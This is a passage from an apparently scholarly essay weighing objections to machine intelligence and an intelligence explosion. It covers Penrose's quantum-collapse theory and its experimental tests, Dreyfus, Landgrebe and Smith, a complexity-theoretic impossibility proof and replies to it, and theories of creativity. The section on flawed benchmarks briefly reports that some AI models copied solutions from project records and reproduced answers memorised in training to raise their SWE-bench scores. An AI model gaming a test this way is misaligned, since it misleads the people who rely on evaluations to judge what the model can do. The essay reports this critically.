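Penrose (1990), in a summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, writes that computation could never properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness. He therefore expects programs to perform worse than people, which challenges the intelligence-explosion argument more directly than Searle's view does.

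### Why ordinary quantum mechanics is not enough

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two states at once, called a superposition. Describing *n* such particles together takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer therefore soon becomes too slow to simulate quantum systems in practice as they grow. But it could still do so given enough time and memory, so a brain that worked as a quantum computer would do nothing non-computable.

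Standard quantum mechanics has two rules. A system left alone changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, which a computer can solve to any desired accuracy. When somebody measures the system, the superposition "collapses" and only one of the possible results appears. The theory gives the probability of each result, and a program can pick one at random with the same probabilities. Randomness alone doesn't help Penrose's argument either, because mathematicians don't use random guesses to see that theorems are true.

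Penrose puts the new physics in the collapse of the quantum state, because physicists disagree about what happens there. Some treat the collapse as a change in what the observer knows. Others think it never happens, and that each possible result occurs in a separate world. Penrose thinks it is a real physical event that needs a new theory, and he expects that theory to be non-computable. He points out that a law can be mathematically exact without being computable. He admitted in 1990 that most physicists apparently saw no need for a new theory.

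### The theory of Hameroff and Penrose

Penrose had no candidate for the part of the brain involved until he met Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist. Together they developed "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR. ("Reduction" is another word for collapse.) Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Neurons contain microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help to give cells their shape. They consist of a protein called tubulin, and each neuron has about a billion tubulins.
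2. Each tubulin can be in either of two states, or in a superposition of both.
3. Signals from other neurons set up, or "orchestrate", a superposition of many tubulins, which can spread between neurons through small openings. It develops according to the Schrödinger equation. This stage is computable.
4. The two states put the atomic nuclei in slightly different places, so their gravity differs. When the difference has lasted long enough, the superposition collapses.
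5. The collapse selects one state for each tubulin, which affects whether neurons fire. Hameroff and Penrose identify this event with a moment of consciousness and propose that the selection is non-computable.

The average time before collapse is τ ≈ ħ/*E*_G, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π (about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and *E*_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If the arrangements are copies of one object in two places, *E*_G is the energy it would take to pull the copies apart against their gravity. More mass in the superposition means a larger *E*_G and a faster collapse. A single electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years, while a cat's superposition would collapse almost instantly.

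A conscious moment every 25 milliseconds requires an *E*_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. A carbon nucleus displaced by its own width contributes about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so the superposition needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that this takes about 20 billion tubulins. If a thousandth of the tubulins in each neuron took part, that would be 20,000 neurons, a plausible number for a thought. They call their figures extremely rough.

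### Would the superposition last long enough?

A superposition is hard to maintain in a warm, wet brain. Its two states push differently on nearby ions and water molecules, which soon become part of the superposition. Physicists call this decoherence. Hameroff and Penrose accept that it would ruin their mechanism, because the random surroundings would trigger the collapse and mask any non-computable influence on the result.

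In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that decoherence takes about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing, and about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule. Orch OR needed 25 milliseconds, which is 250 billion times longer than his estimate for a microtubule.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. In Orch OR, the superposed positions of each nucleus are only about a nucleus's width apart, much less than he assumed. With this and other corrections, they calculated coherence times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that ordered water and a protein gel around the microtubules could shield them and extend these times about a thousandfold. It was reasonable to ask for a calculation about their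 own model, but the corrected times are still hundreds of times too short without the shielding, which was a further hypothesis.

In *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), Rosa and Faber disagreed with parts of both papers. They concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, though some other quantum theory of the brain might be compatible with it.

Hameroff and Penrose have since suggested that each collapse might take only 10⁻⁸ seconds, and that consciousness follows a slower rhythm produced by the fast vibrations together. A superposition could last that long by Hagan's estimate, but by Tegmark's it would still be too short by a factor of 100,000. The faster collapse also requires far more mass. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that the microtubules of about a billion neurons would have to be in a single superposition.

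They also cite evidence that plants use quantum effects in photosynthesis at ordinary temperatures. This refutes the claim that such effects can't occur in warm, living things. But the reported effects lasted less than a trillionth of a second and involved a few molecules, so they give little support to a superposition spanning thousands of neurons.

The dispute over decoherence is only about whether the brain has large-scale quantum effects. If Tegmark is right, Orch OR is false. But even if he is wrong and the brain is a quantum computer, an ordinary computer could simulate it in principle.

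### The underground test of gravity-related collapse

The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a formula for the collapse time similar to Penrose's. If a particle's mass sits at a single point, *E*_G is infinite and the collapse is instantaneous, which is absurd. The mass therefore has to be spread over some width, *R*₀. Diósi left this width to be determined by experiment. Penrose uses the spread that quantum mechanics already gives each nucleus's position, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in a cold germanium crystal.

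Diósi also supplied an equation for how collapse happens. In his version, random collapses constantly jostle every particle, and jostled charges give off radiation. A smaller *R*₀ should produce more radiation. Physicists can therefore look for collapse in an ordinary lump of matter, without putting anything large into a superposition.

*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays. The team shielded a germanium detector with copper and lead and collected data for about 62 days. They counted 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with the 506 predicted by their simulation of known radioactivity. With Penrose's value for *R*₀, their formula implies about 140,000 extra events. They concluded that *R*₀ must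 be more than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

Members of the team later objected to claims that they had refuted gravity-related collapse altogether. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experiment excluded Penrose's width *combined with* Diósi's equation. Penrose has no equation of his own for the process, and his argument alone doesn't predict radiation. His formula for the collapse time remains untested. A newer result from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, raises the minimum width under Diósi's equation to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

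These limits are still a problem for Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose's estimate of 20 billion tubulins treats the mass of a carbon nucleus as a ball with a radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. If Diósi's equation is right, the mass is spread at least 180,000 times more widely. Moving mass that spread out by the width of a nucleus hardly changes its distribution, so *E*_G would be tiny and the collapse much too slow. Penrose can reject Diósi's equation, but he then needs another one that produces the same collapse times without the radiation.

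A direct test would be to put a fairly heavy object into a superposition and time the collapse. Penrose and others proposed using a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. When Donadi and colleagues wrote their paper, the heaviest molecules in comparable interference experiments weighed about 10⁻²³ kilograms.

A successful direct test would show that gravity causes collapse, but not that the brain uses it or that the results are non-computable, so Penrose's main claim about the mind would remain open. In Diósi's version the results are random, and a computer can simulate his equation.

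### Experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan passed alternating current through single microtubules. Hameroff and Penrose report that microtubules, which normally insulate very well, conducted extremely well at certain frequencies, such as 8.9 megahertz. Unlike ordinary wires, longer microtubules also conducted better than shorter ones. Hameroff and Penrose call this clear evidence of coherent quantum states at brain temperature. That claim goes too far, because classical objects also resonate at particular frequencies, and even quantum conduction would not show that billions of tubulins can share one superposition.

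Other experiments use anaesthetics, which remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's activity intact. In one that Hameroff and Penrose consider the most definitive up to 2013, researchers traced a fluorescent anaesthetic in tadpoles. The tadpoles stopped moving, apparently because the drug bound to microtubules in their brains. In 2024 a group led by Michael Wiest found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane.

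These results suggest that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. But microtubules also carry supplies around the neuron, so interfering with them could affect its firing through classical processes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the vision scientist Stanley Klein complained in 1995 that Penrose had never identified a change in the connections between neurons that quantum processes could make and classical ones couldn't. Neither anaesthetic experiment demonstrates such a change or bears on whether brain processes are non-computable.

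### The missing law

Orch OR has no equation for step 5. Hameroff and Penrose say only that the collapse could select states "in accordance with some non-computational new physics". They do give a formula for the average time of collapse, which a pocket calculator can evaluate.

An experiment alone probably could not show that collapse is non-computable. If physicists recorded the results of a million collapses, a program could reproduce the list simply by storing it. They would have good reason to believe the process is non-computable only if they had a well-tested law and could prove that no computer can follow it. Nobody has proposed such a law for collapse.

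The case for non-computable physics therefore still depends mostly on the argument from Gödel's theorem, as Chalmers and McDermott both said in 1995. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that even a sound Gödel argument would support Penrose's physics. Penrose also appeals to Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of conscious experience. If classical physics can't explain them, that might be a reason to look for quantum effects, but not to think those effects are non-computable.

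If Penrose is wrong only about this last step, an emulation could imitate each collapse with a random choice. Nobody knows of anything the emulated person would then be unable to do.

### A machine that is not a computer

Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right about everything, engineers might still build an artificial device that uses the same non-computable process as the brain.

Penrose largely agrees. He wrote in 1990 that a properly intelligent device would have to harness this physics, though he preferred not to call it a "machine", and that we don't understand the physics well enough to build one, even in principle. In his view, then, artificial intelligence is possible but must wait for a revolution in physics, which could still come within the centuries that Chalmers's equivalence premise allows.

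People who make this reply give up the idea that intelligence is software. Anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a program, change one line in some of them, see which do best and delete the rest. Each copy of Penrose's device would need its own special hardware. Designers also couldn't fully test a new version on an ordinary computer before building it, because they couldn't simulate the part that mattered most.

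Another obstacle Penrose mentions is that nobody can copy a quantum state without destroying the information in the original. This matters less than it seems to. The rule doesn't prevent a factory from building many devices to the same design and preparing them all in the same known state. It would be a serious problem if a device stored what it had learned in an unknown quantum state, because each new device would then have to learn everything for itself. But in Orch OR the quantum phases alternate with classical ones, and memories can be stored classically, so engineers could in principle read and transfer them.

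An explosion could still happen, but it would probably be much slower. In one of Chalmers's examples, each generation is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the last. The first takes two years to design its successor, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Ignoring physical limits, any number of generations fits into four years. But if every generation needed a new device that took a year to build, however quickly its designer thought, a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take at least 49 years, because it requires 49 generations at 10% each.

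Penrose's devices also couldn't be copied the way programs can. Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. A good researcher that is a program can be copied a million times as soon as there are enough computers to run the copies, but someone would have to manufacture each additional Penrose device.

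## Is intelligence too complex to be modelled or learned?

Even if a computer could in principle simulate everything the brain does, people might never be able to produce the program. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human know-how can't be written down as rules. More recent critics argue that the brain is too complex to model, or that a program would take impossibly long to learn to behave like a person from examples. If any of these arguments is right, software won't reach human-level intelligence, even if the objections based on consciousness and Gödel's theorem fail.

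### Dreyfus on rules and relevance

When Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, an AI program was usually a set of facts and rules that programmers had typed in. He thought that the researchers who wrote such programs took four things for granted:

1. The brain works with on/off signals, like the switches in a computer.
2. The mind thinks by applying rules to pieces of information.
3. Somebody can state in exact rules whatever people know how to do, even if people don't follow those rules when they do it.
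4. The world consists of separate facts that mean the same in every context, so a programmer can list them.

The first two are about people, and a machine could match human performance even if both were false. The other two matter more because programmers who write knowledge down by hand rely on them.

Dreyfus objected to the third because skilled people don't seem to use rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a learner driver who changes into second gear at ten miles an hour because an instructor said so. An experienced driver changes gear when it feels right and may not notice doing it. Dreyfus called this skilled coping. He thought that all explicit reasoning depends on it, and that rules mostly help beginners.

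His objection to the fourth was about relevance. People betting on a horse usually consider its age, its past races, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program with millions of facts would need rules for picking out the ones that matter today. Those rules would have exceptions, so it would need more rules for when to apply them, and so on.

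Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was attacking. The best-known attempt to prove him wrong was Cyc, which began in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand, but it never acquired anything like a person's common sense. Explicit rules did much better in chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, relied on fast search and on experts' hand-tuned scoring of positions, and had nothing like a grandmaster's intuition. Deep Blue doesn't solve the relevance problem, because the rules of chess settle in advance which facts matter, but it does show that a machine can beat skilled people without having their kind of skill.

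### How far learned networks escape the objection

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until the useful parts of the input have the most influence on the output, so nobody has to give the network a list of relevant facts. In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could translate "The box was in the pen", because it would have to know that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. Today's language models handle the sentence easily, although no programmer wrote a rule about playpens. Dreyfus objected to rules about boxes and horses, not to the arithmetic a network does with its weights.

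Dreyfus accepted that networks avoid his original objection. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he objected instead that any set of examples can be generalised in countless ways, and that a network may generalise in a way that no person would. He illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network trained to spot tanks in photographs. The pictures with tanks were from different days than those without, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Dreyfus doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and had a similar body.

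Networks still make mistakes of this kind. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing learns a good deal about what people find relevant. A machine that designs processors also doesn't have to generalise as people do, because engineers can test its designs and reject the bad ones. Lacking a body seems a much bigger handicap for a machine that looks after a toddler than for one that designs processors.

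Jerry Fodor argued that the relevance problem would take too much computing time, because almost anything a person knows might bear on what they should believe next, and no computer could check it all. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) translates objections like this into computational terms. He classifies Fodor's as a claim that human-level language *may* take too much computation, since Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve the relevance problem exactly. People often overlook something important, and a machine that sometimes does the same could still match them.

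### Complex systems and ergodicity

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further than Dreyfus. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but argue that intelligence comes from a complex system, a human organism in its environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially. They conclude that computers, which can only run models, can't reproduce what the system does.

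By "complex" they mean more than complicated. A complex system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts depend on one another, it evolves, and no fixed set of variables covers all the states it might get into. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal part of the argument on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity *X*, if the average of *X* over one endless run equals its average *E*[*X*] across all possible runs:

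lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = *E*[*X*]

Rolling dice is a simple example of an ergodic process. The average of a million rolls of one die is about 3.5, and so is the average of a million dice rolled once. A process is non-ergodic if these two kinds of average differ, or if the first never converges.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5% a round. If four players start with £100 each and get the four possible results of two rounds, they end up with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. A win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so over a long game the player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds the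 average across all possible results is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p, and only about one player in seven is ahead.

Training a machine learning program reduces its average error on a set of examples. The mathematical guarantee that the program will do equally well on new cases assumes that those cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human life is non-ergodic, new cases never come from the old distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on new cases.

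The argument is weakest where it infers "the distribution changes" from "non-ergodic". In the gamble the odds never change, so a learner could work them out from a few hundred rounds, and a programmer could simulate the game in three lines. Or suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic because no single run matches the average of 50% heads across all runs, but after 100 tosses anyone can predict the rest about as well as possible.

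Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack recurrent patterns. Their case therefore depends on the claim that intelligent behaviour has too few stable patterns to learn from, and ergodicity doesn't establish that. Grammar, arithmetic and the behaviour of transistors hardly change from year to year. The missing guarantee is a gap in learning theory, but a program can do well without that guarantee.

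### Does a machine need a model of the whole brain?

Defenders of AI sometimes cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that these theorems apply only to a fixed function and don't show that training will ever find the right network. The theorems still make it unlikely that networks are too simple to represent intelligent behaviour.

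The other defence is Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith have three objections:

1. The principle is a conjecture about physics, and they think modern physics doesn't support it.
2. A simulation needs the brain's equations and its starting state. Nobody could obtain these for about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings.
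3. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path through life. It wouldn't predict an open environment.

The second objection is a good argument against simulating every particle, but Chalmers's emulation argument needs only an approximate copy. The third doesn't refute the emulation argument, because an emulated engineer would only have to do her job, and the real engineer does that without being able to predict an open environment.

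Systems that aren't based on a brain avoid the second objection. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, since drugs and illnesses that disturb only part of the brain's function impair it. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but a different kind of system may not need the same ones, just as an electric car doesn't need a petrol car's fuel pump. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a bottle of water becomes non-ergodic as soon as someone heats or shakes it. But a thermostat can keep a hot-water tank at the right temperature even though nobody can model every molecule in it.

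The argument also comes close to implying that brains can't be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. Since they are materialists, they must think a physical object can do this. Non-ergodic surroundings therefore don't make intelligence impossible.

They can answer that the brain manages this without a mathematical model, whereas a computer needs one that nobody can write. But nobody has to write the model, since evolution produced the brain without any description of how it would work, and engineers don't know in advance what rule a network will end up following. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can go as far as evolution did. The phrase "without any preparation" also doesn't fit the brain well, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution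 and a long childhood have shaped it.

### What flawed benchmarks show

Second, Landgrebe and Smith challenge the evidence that AI systems are becoming generally capable, which comes largely from benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real faults and requests from public software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection that human reviewers had checked.

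OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems or answers in training, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

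Landgrebe and Smith then point to SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. They rightly add that the new problems are longer and harder, which explains some of the gap. But the 23% figure dates from September 2025, and three months later OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2. Landgrebe and Smith don't mention this rise in their paper, which they wrote in October 2026.

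The newer test was faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If nobody can pass those, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%. Other faults push scores up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. So neither the 23% nor the later scores are good evidence of what models can do.

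Automatic scores exaggerate how useful AI-written code is. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had people who maintain software projects judge whether they would accept AI-written solutions. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the human-written reference solutions. Landgrebe and Smith themselves remark in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if somebody carefully reviews their output.

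Other tests have similar problems. When researchers hid wrong answers from multiple-choice questions, some models could guess the missing text, which suggests that they had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

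They concede that none of this proves their thesis. A flawed test can't show whether a machine has an ability, let alone prove that no machine could ever have it.

### Tasks that nobody has seen before

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training, because they can't cope with sequences of symbols that weren't in their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any conversation of a few hundred words is a new sequence. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail at new *kinds* of problem. Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that models built to reason at length failed at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles were large enough.

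ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the prediction. It consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, doesn't publish the games it uses for scoring. People can solve all of these games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%.

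The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier scores. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to it during a long game.

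A score of 62.7% is well below the human level, and the foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games also have fixed rules and a common format, and companies can practise on the published ones. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably say that the real world is much less orderly. But even a score of 30% would be hard to explain if machines couldn't cope with unfamiliar problems at all.

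### A proof that learning is intractable

A third objection starts from premises that most defenders of AI accept. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume that thinking is a kind of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They claim to prove that nobody can find it by learning from data, because the search is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it, by any method, grows faster than every fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Large cases therefore soon take too long to solve.

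They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can collect as many samples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. A string of up to *n* binary digits describes each situation. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable in each situation, chance is 1%, and the program has to beat 1% by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows. The program can still fail most of the time. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

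The proof links this to a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The samples are strings of *n* digits, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this task is intractable under standard assumptions about computation.

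The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in a reasonable time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give *M* the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program that *M* produces on new samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none, because *M* would have found something better than guessing.
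5. So *M* solves Perfect-vs-Chance in a reasonable time, which is impossible. Therefore *M* doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual use but behaves wrongly in a vast number of situations. They add that engineers can't avoid this result by having a system learn one ability at a time, because combining the abilities would then have to be intractable.

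### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the mistake is in step 2. *M* is supposed to be good at learning human behaviour, but in step 2 it has to learn labels that could come from almost any process. A method might be good at learning human behaviour but bad at learning such labels. If AI-by-Learning means learning from any data, the proof works, but it shows only that no method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

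Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, or to label the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012.

Photographs and human behaviour both have a great deal of structure. A chess player makes legal moves, for example. A learning method can have a built-in preference for the kind of structure its data are likely to have, as some image-recognition networks do. The hardest data to learn from might come from a cryptographic function designed to hide any pattern, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles such data.

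The proof's low standard of success causes another difficulty. Nearly every random string of 100 characters is gibberish, so a program that typed at random would almost never reply suitably to a message. Language models beat that standard easily. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may succeed in trivially simple situations and say it must fail in realistic ones. But their theorem describes how the difficulty grows as *n* increases without limit, and it doesn't specify the size at which learning becomes impractical.

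Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour exactly in mathematical terms and show that it is hard to learn even for a method with suitable preferences. He considers one possible repair based on people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms, but they usually need pen and paper to do this. Including the written steps in the data makes learning easier, while leaving them out makes the problem artificial.

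Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) they again call AI systems decoys, and van Rooij told her employer, Radboud University, that researchers can't rely on AI as if it were "a cheat code".

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds his own version of the argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, he argues, either something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth, or the standard assumptions about which problems are intractable are wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem covers only learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution didn't use. But engineers who reward a system for solving problems aren't limited to such samples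 either.

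## What is creativity, and what would it mean to formalise it?

Even if machines can learn most of what people know, they might still be unable to invent. An intelligence explosion requires invention, because each machine has to design one better than itself. People who doubt that software can invent often say that creativity can't be formalised, but they disagree about what "creativity" and "formalised" mean.

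### New, valuable and perhaps something more

Most psychologists who define creativity call it the ability to produce things that are new and valuable. Novelty alone isn't enough because, as Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790, there can be "original nonsense". A random string of letters is probably new, but not creative. Psychologists often study creativity without defining it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), only 38% of the studies in one sample gave a definition. Many researchers ask experts to rate the results, with painters judging paintings and authors judging stories.

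In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so whichever of them came second was P-creative but not H-creative. An intelligence explosion needs H-creativity, because a machine that only reinvented its own design would not improve on it. P-creativity is still good evidence of ability, because the thinking behind an idea is no worse if someone else had the idea first.

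Philosophers disagree about whether creative things must be valuable. Berys Gaut thinks a creative method of torture only has to be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer, and argue that it could be creative without being good even at torture. This disagreement hardly matters for an intelligence explosion, which requires machines to produce designs that work, whether or not designs that don't work can also be creative.

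Some philosophers add conditions about how the thing came about. Boden requires surprise. Maria Kronfeldner requires that the creator didn't copy the idea and didn't fully foresee it. Gaut and several others require an agent. A snowflake may be new and beautiful, but it isn't creative, because nobody made it.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea:

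- Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump.
- Exploration finds new possibilities within an accepted way of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A family of programs called BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates the size of a planet's orbit to the time it takes, by looking for mathematical patterns in old data. Its programmers had already told it to look for such patterns.
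- Transformation changes the rules of the space. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms in organic molecules form open chains. Friedrich Kekulé proposed that those in benzene form a ring, which the old rule excluded.

Boden admits that the boundary between exploration and transformation is vague, because even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before. She also warns against looking down on exploration, which is how most scientists spend nearly all their time.

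Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers. A program can join ideas at random, but it needs vast knowledge of the world to tell which combinations are interesting. In 2009 no program had anything like the knowledge of an ordinary adult. Language models have since learned a great deal of it from text, so this obstacle is now much smaller.

### Kant's objection

According to Kant, genius is "a talent for producing that for which no determinate rule can be given". If creativity is by nature what rules can't capture, and a program is a set of rules, then it seems no program can be creative.

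Kant was writing about fine art. He denied that even Newton was a genius, because he thought good scientific theories came from careful use of a method. On his view, designing a better computer probably wouldn't take genius either. *A New Look at Kant's Genius* points out that Kant gives a second, incompatible account, in which genius supplies only the raw material and a trained talent has to give it form.

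Later writers have applied similar ideas to creativity in general. The psychologist Teresa Amabile holds that a creative task has no clear path to its solution. Gaut argues that nobody can act creatively by following an exact plan, because they would know in advance what they were going to produce and how. But someone can follow an exact procedure for finding the millionth prime number without knowing in advance what the number will be.

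Kant's objection confuses the rules that a process obeys with the rules of the field it contributes to. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex who developed electronic circuits with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the best. The team wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, but the algorithm produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The receiver's behaviour depended on the order in which the switches had been set, and even on a soldering iron left plugged in.

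The computer followed its program throughout, but no rule of electronics tells an engineer to make an oscillator from a radio that picks up signals from a nearby monitor. The circuit is a poor example of *valuable* novelty, because it might have stopped working if someone had moved the monitor. But it shows that a process can follow exact rules while its product follows no known rule of its field. The same is presumably true of people, since a poet's neurons follow the laws of physics even if the poem follows no known rule of poetry.

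The philosopher Carl Hausman made the stronger claim that a truly creative product can't be explained or predicted from earlier events, even in principle. That would rule out creative programs. But an idea can have causes and still be new, and Kronfeldner replies that Hausman's claim would also make every human invention a kind of miracle.

Zappulli, in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, gives a different reason for doubt. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text, a man receives a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. It is too heavy for a water container and too big for a ladle, so he destroys it. His friend asks why he didn't use it as a boat. Zappulli argues that this kind of creativity means seeing things in new ways, which requires a living body that interacts with the world. This may well describe how people come up with such ideas, but it doesn't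 show that a program couldn't reach equally useful ideas another way.

### Wiggins's framework

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned Boden's account into mathematics. The main parts are:

- *U*, the universe of all possible items, finished or unfinished.
- *R*, the rules that pick out the accepted conceptual space, *C*, from *U*.
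- *T*, the search strategy, which leads from items already considered to new ones.
- *E*, the evaluation, which picks out the valuable items.

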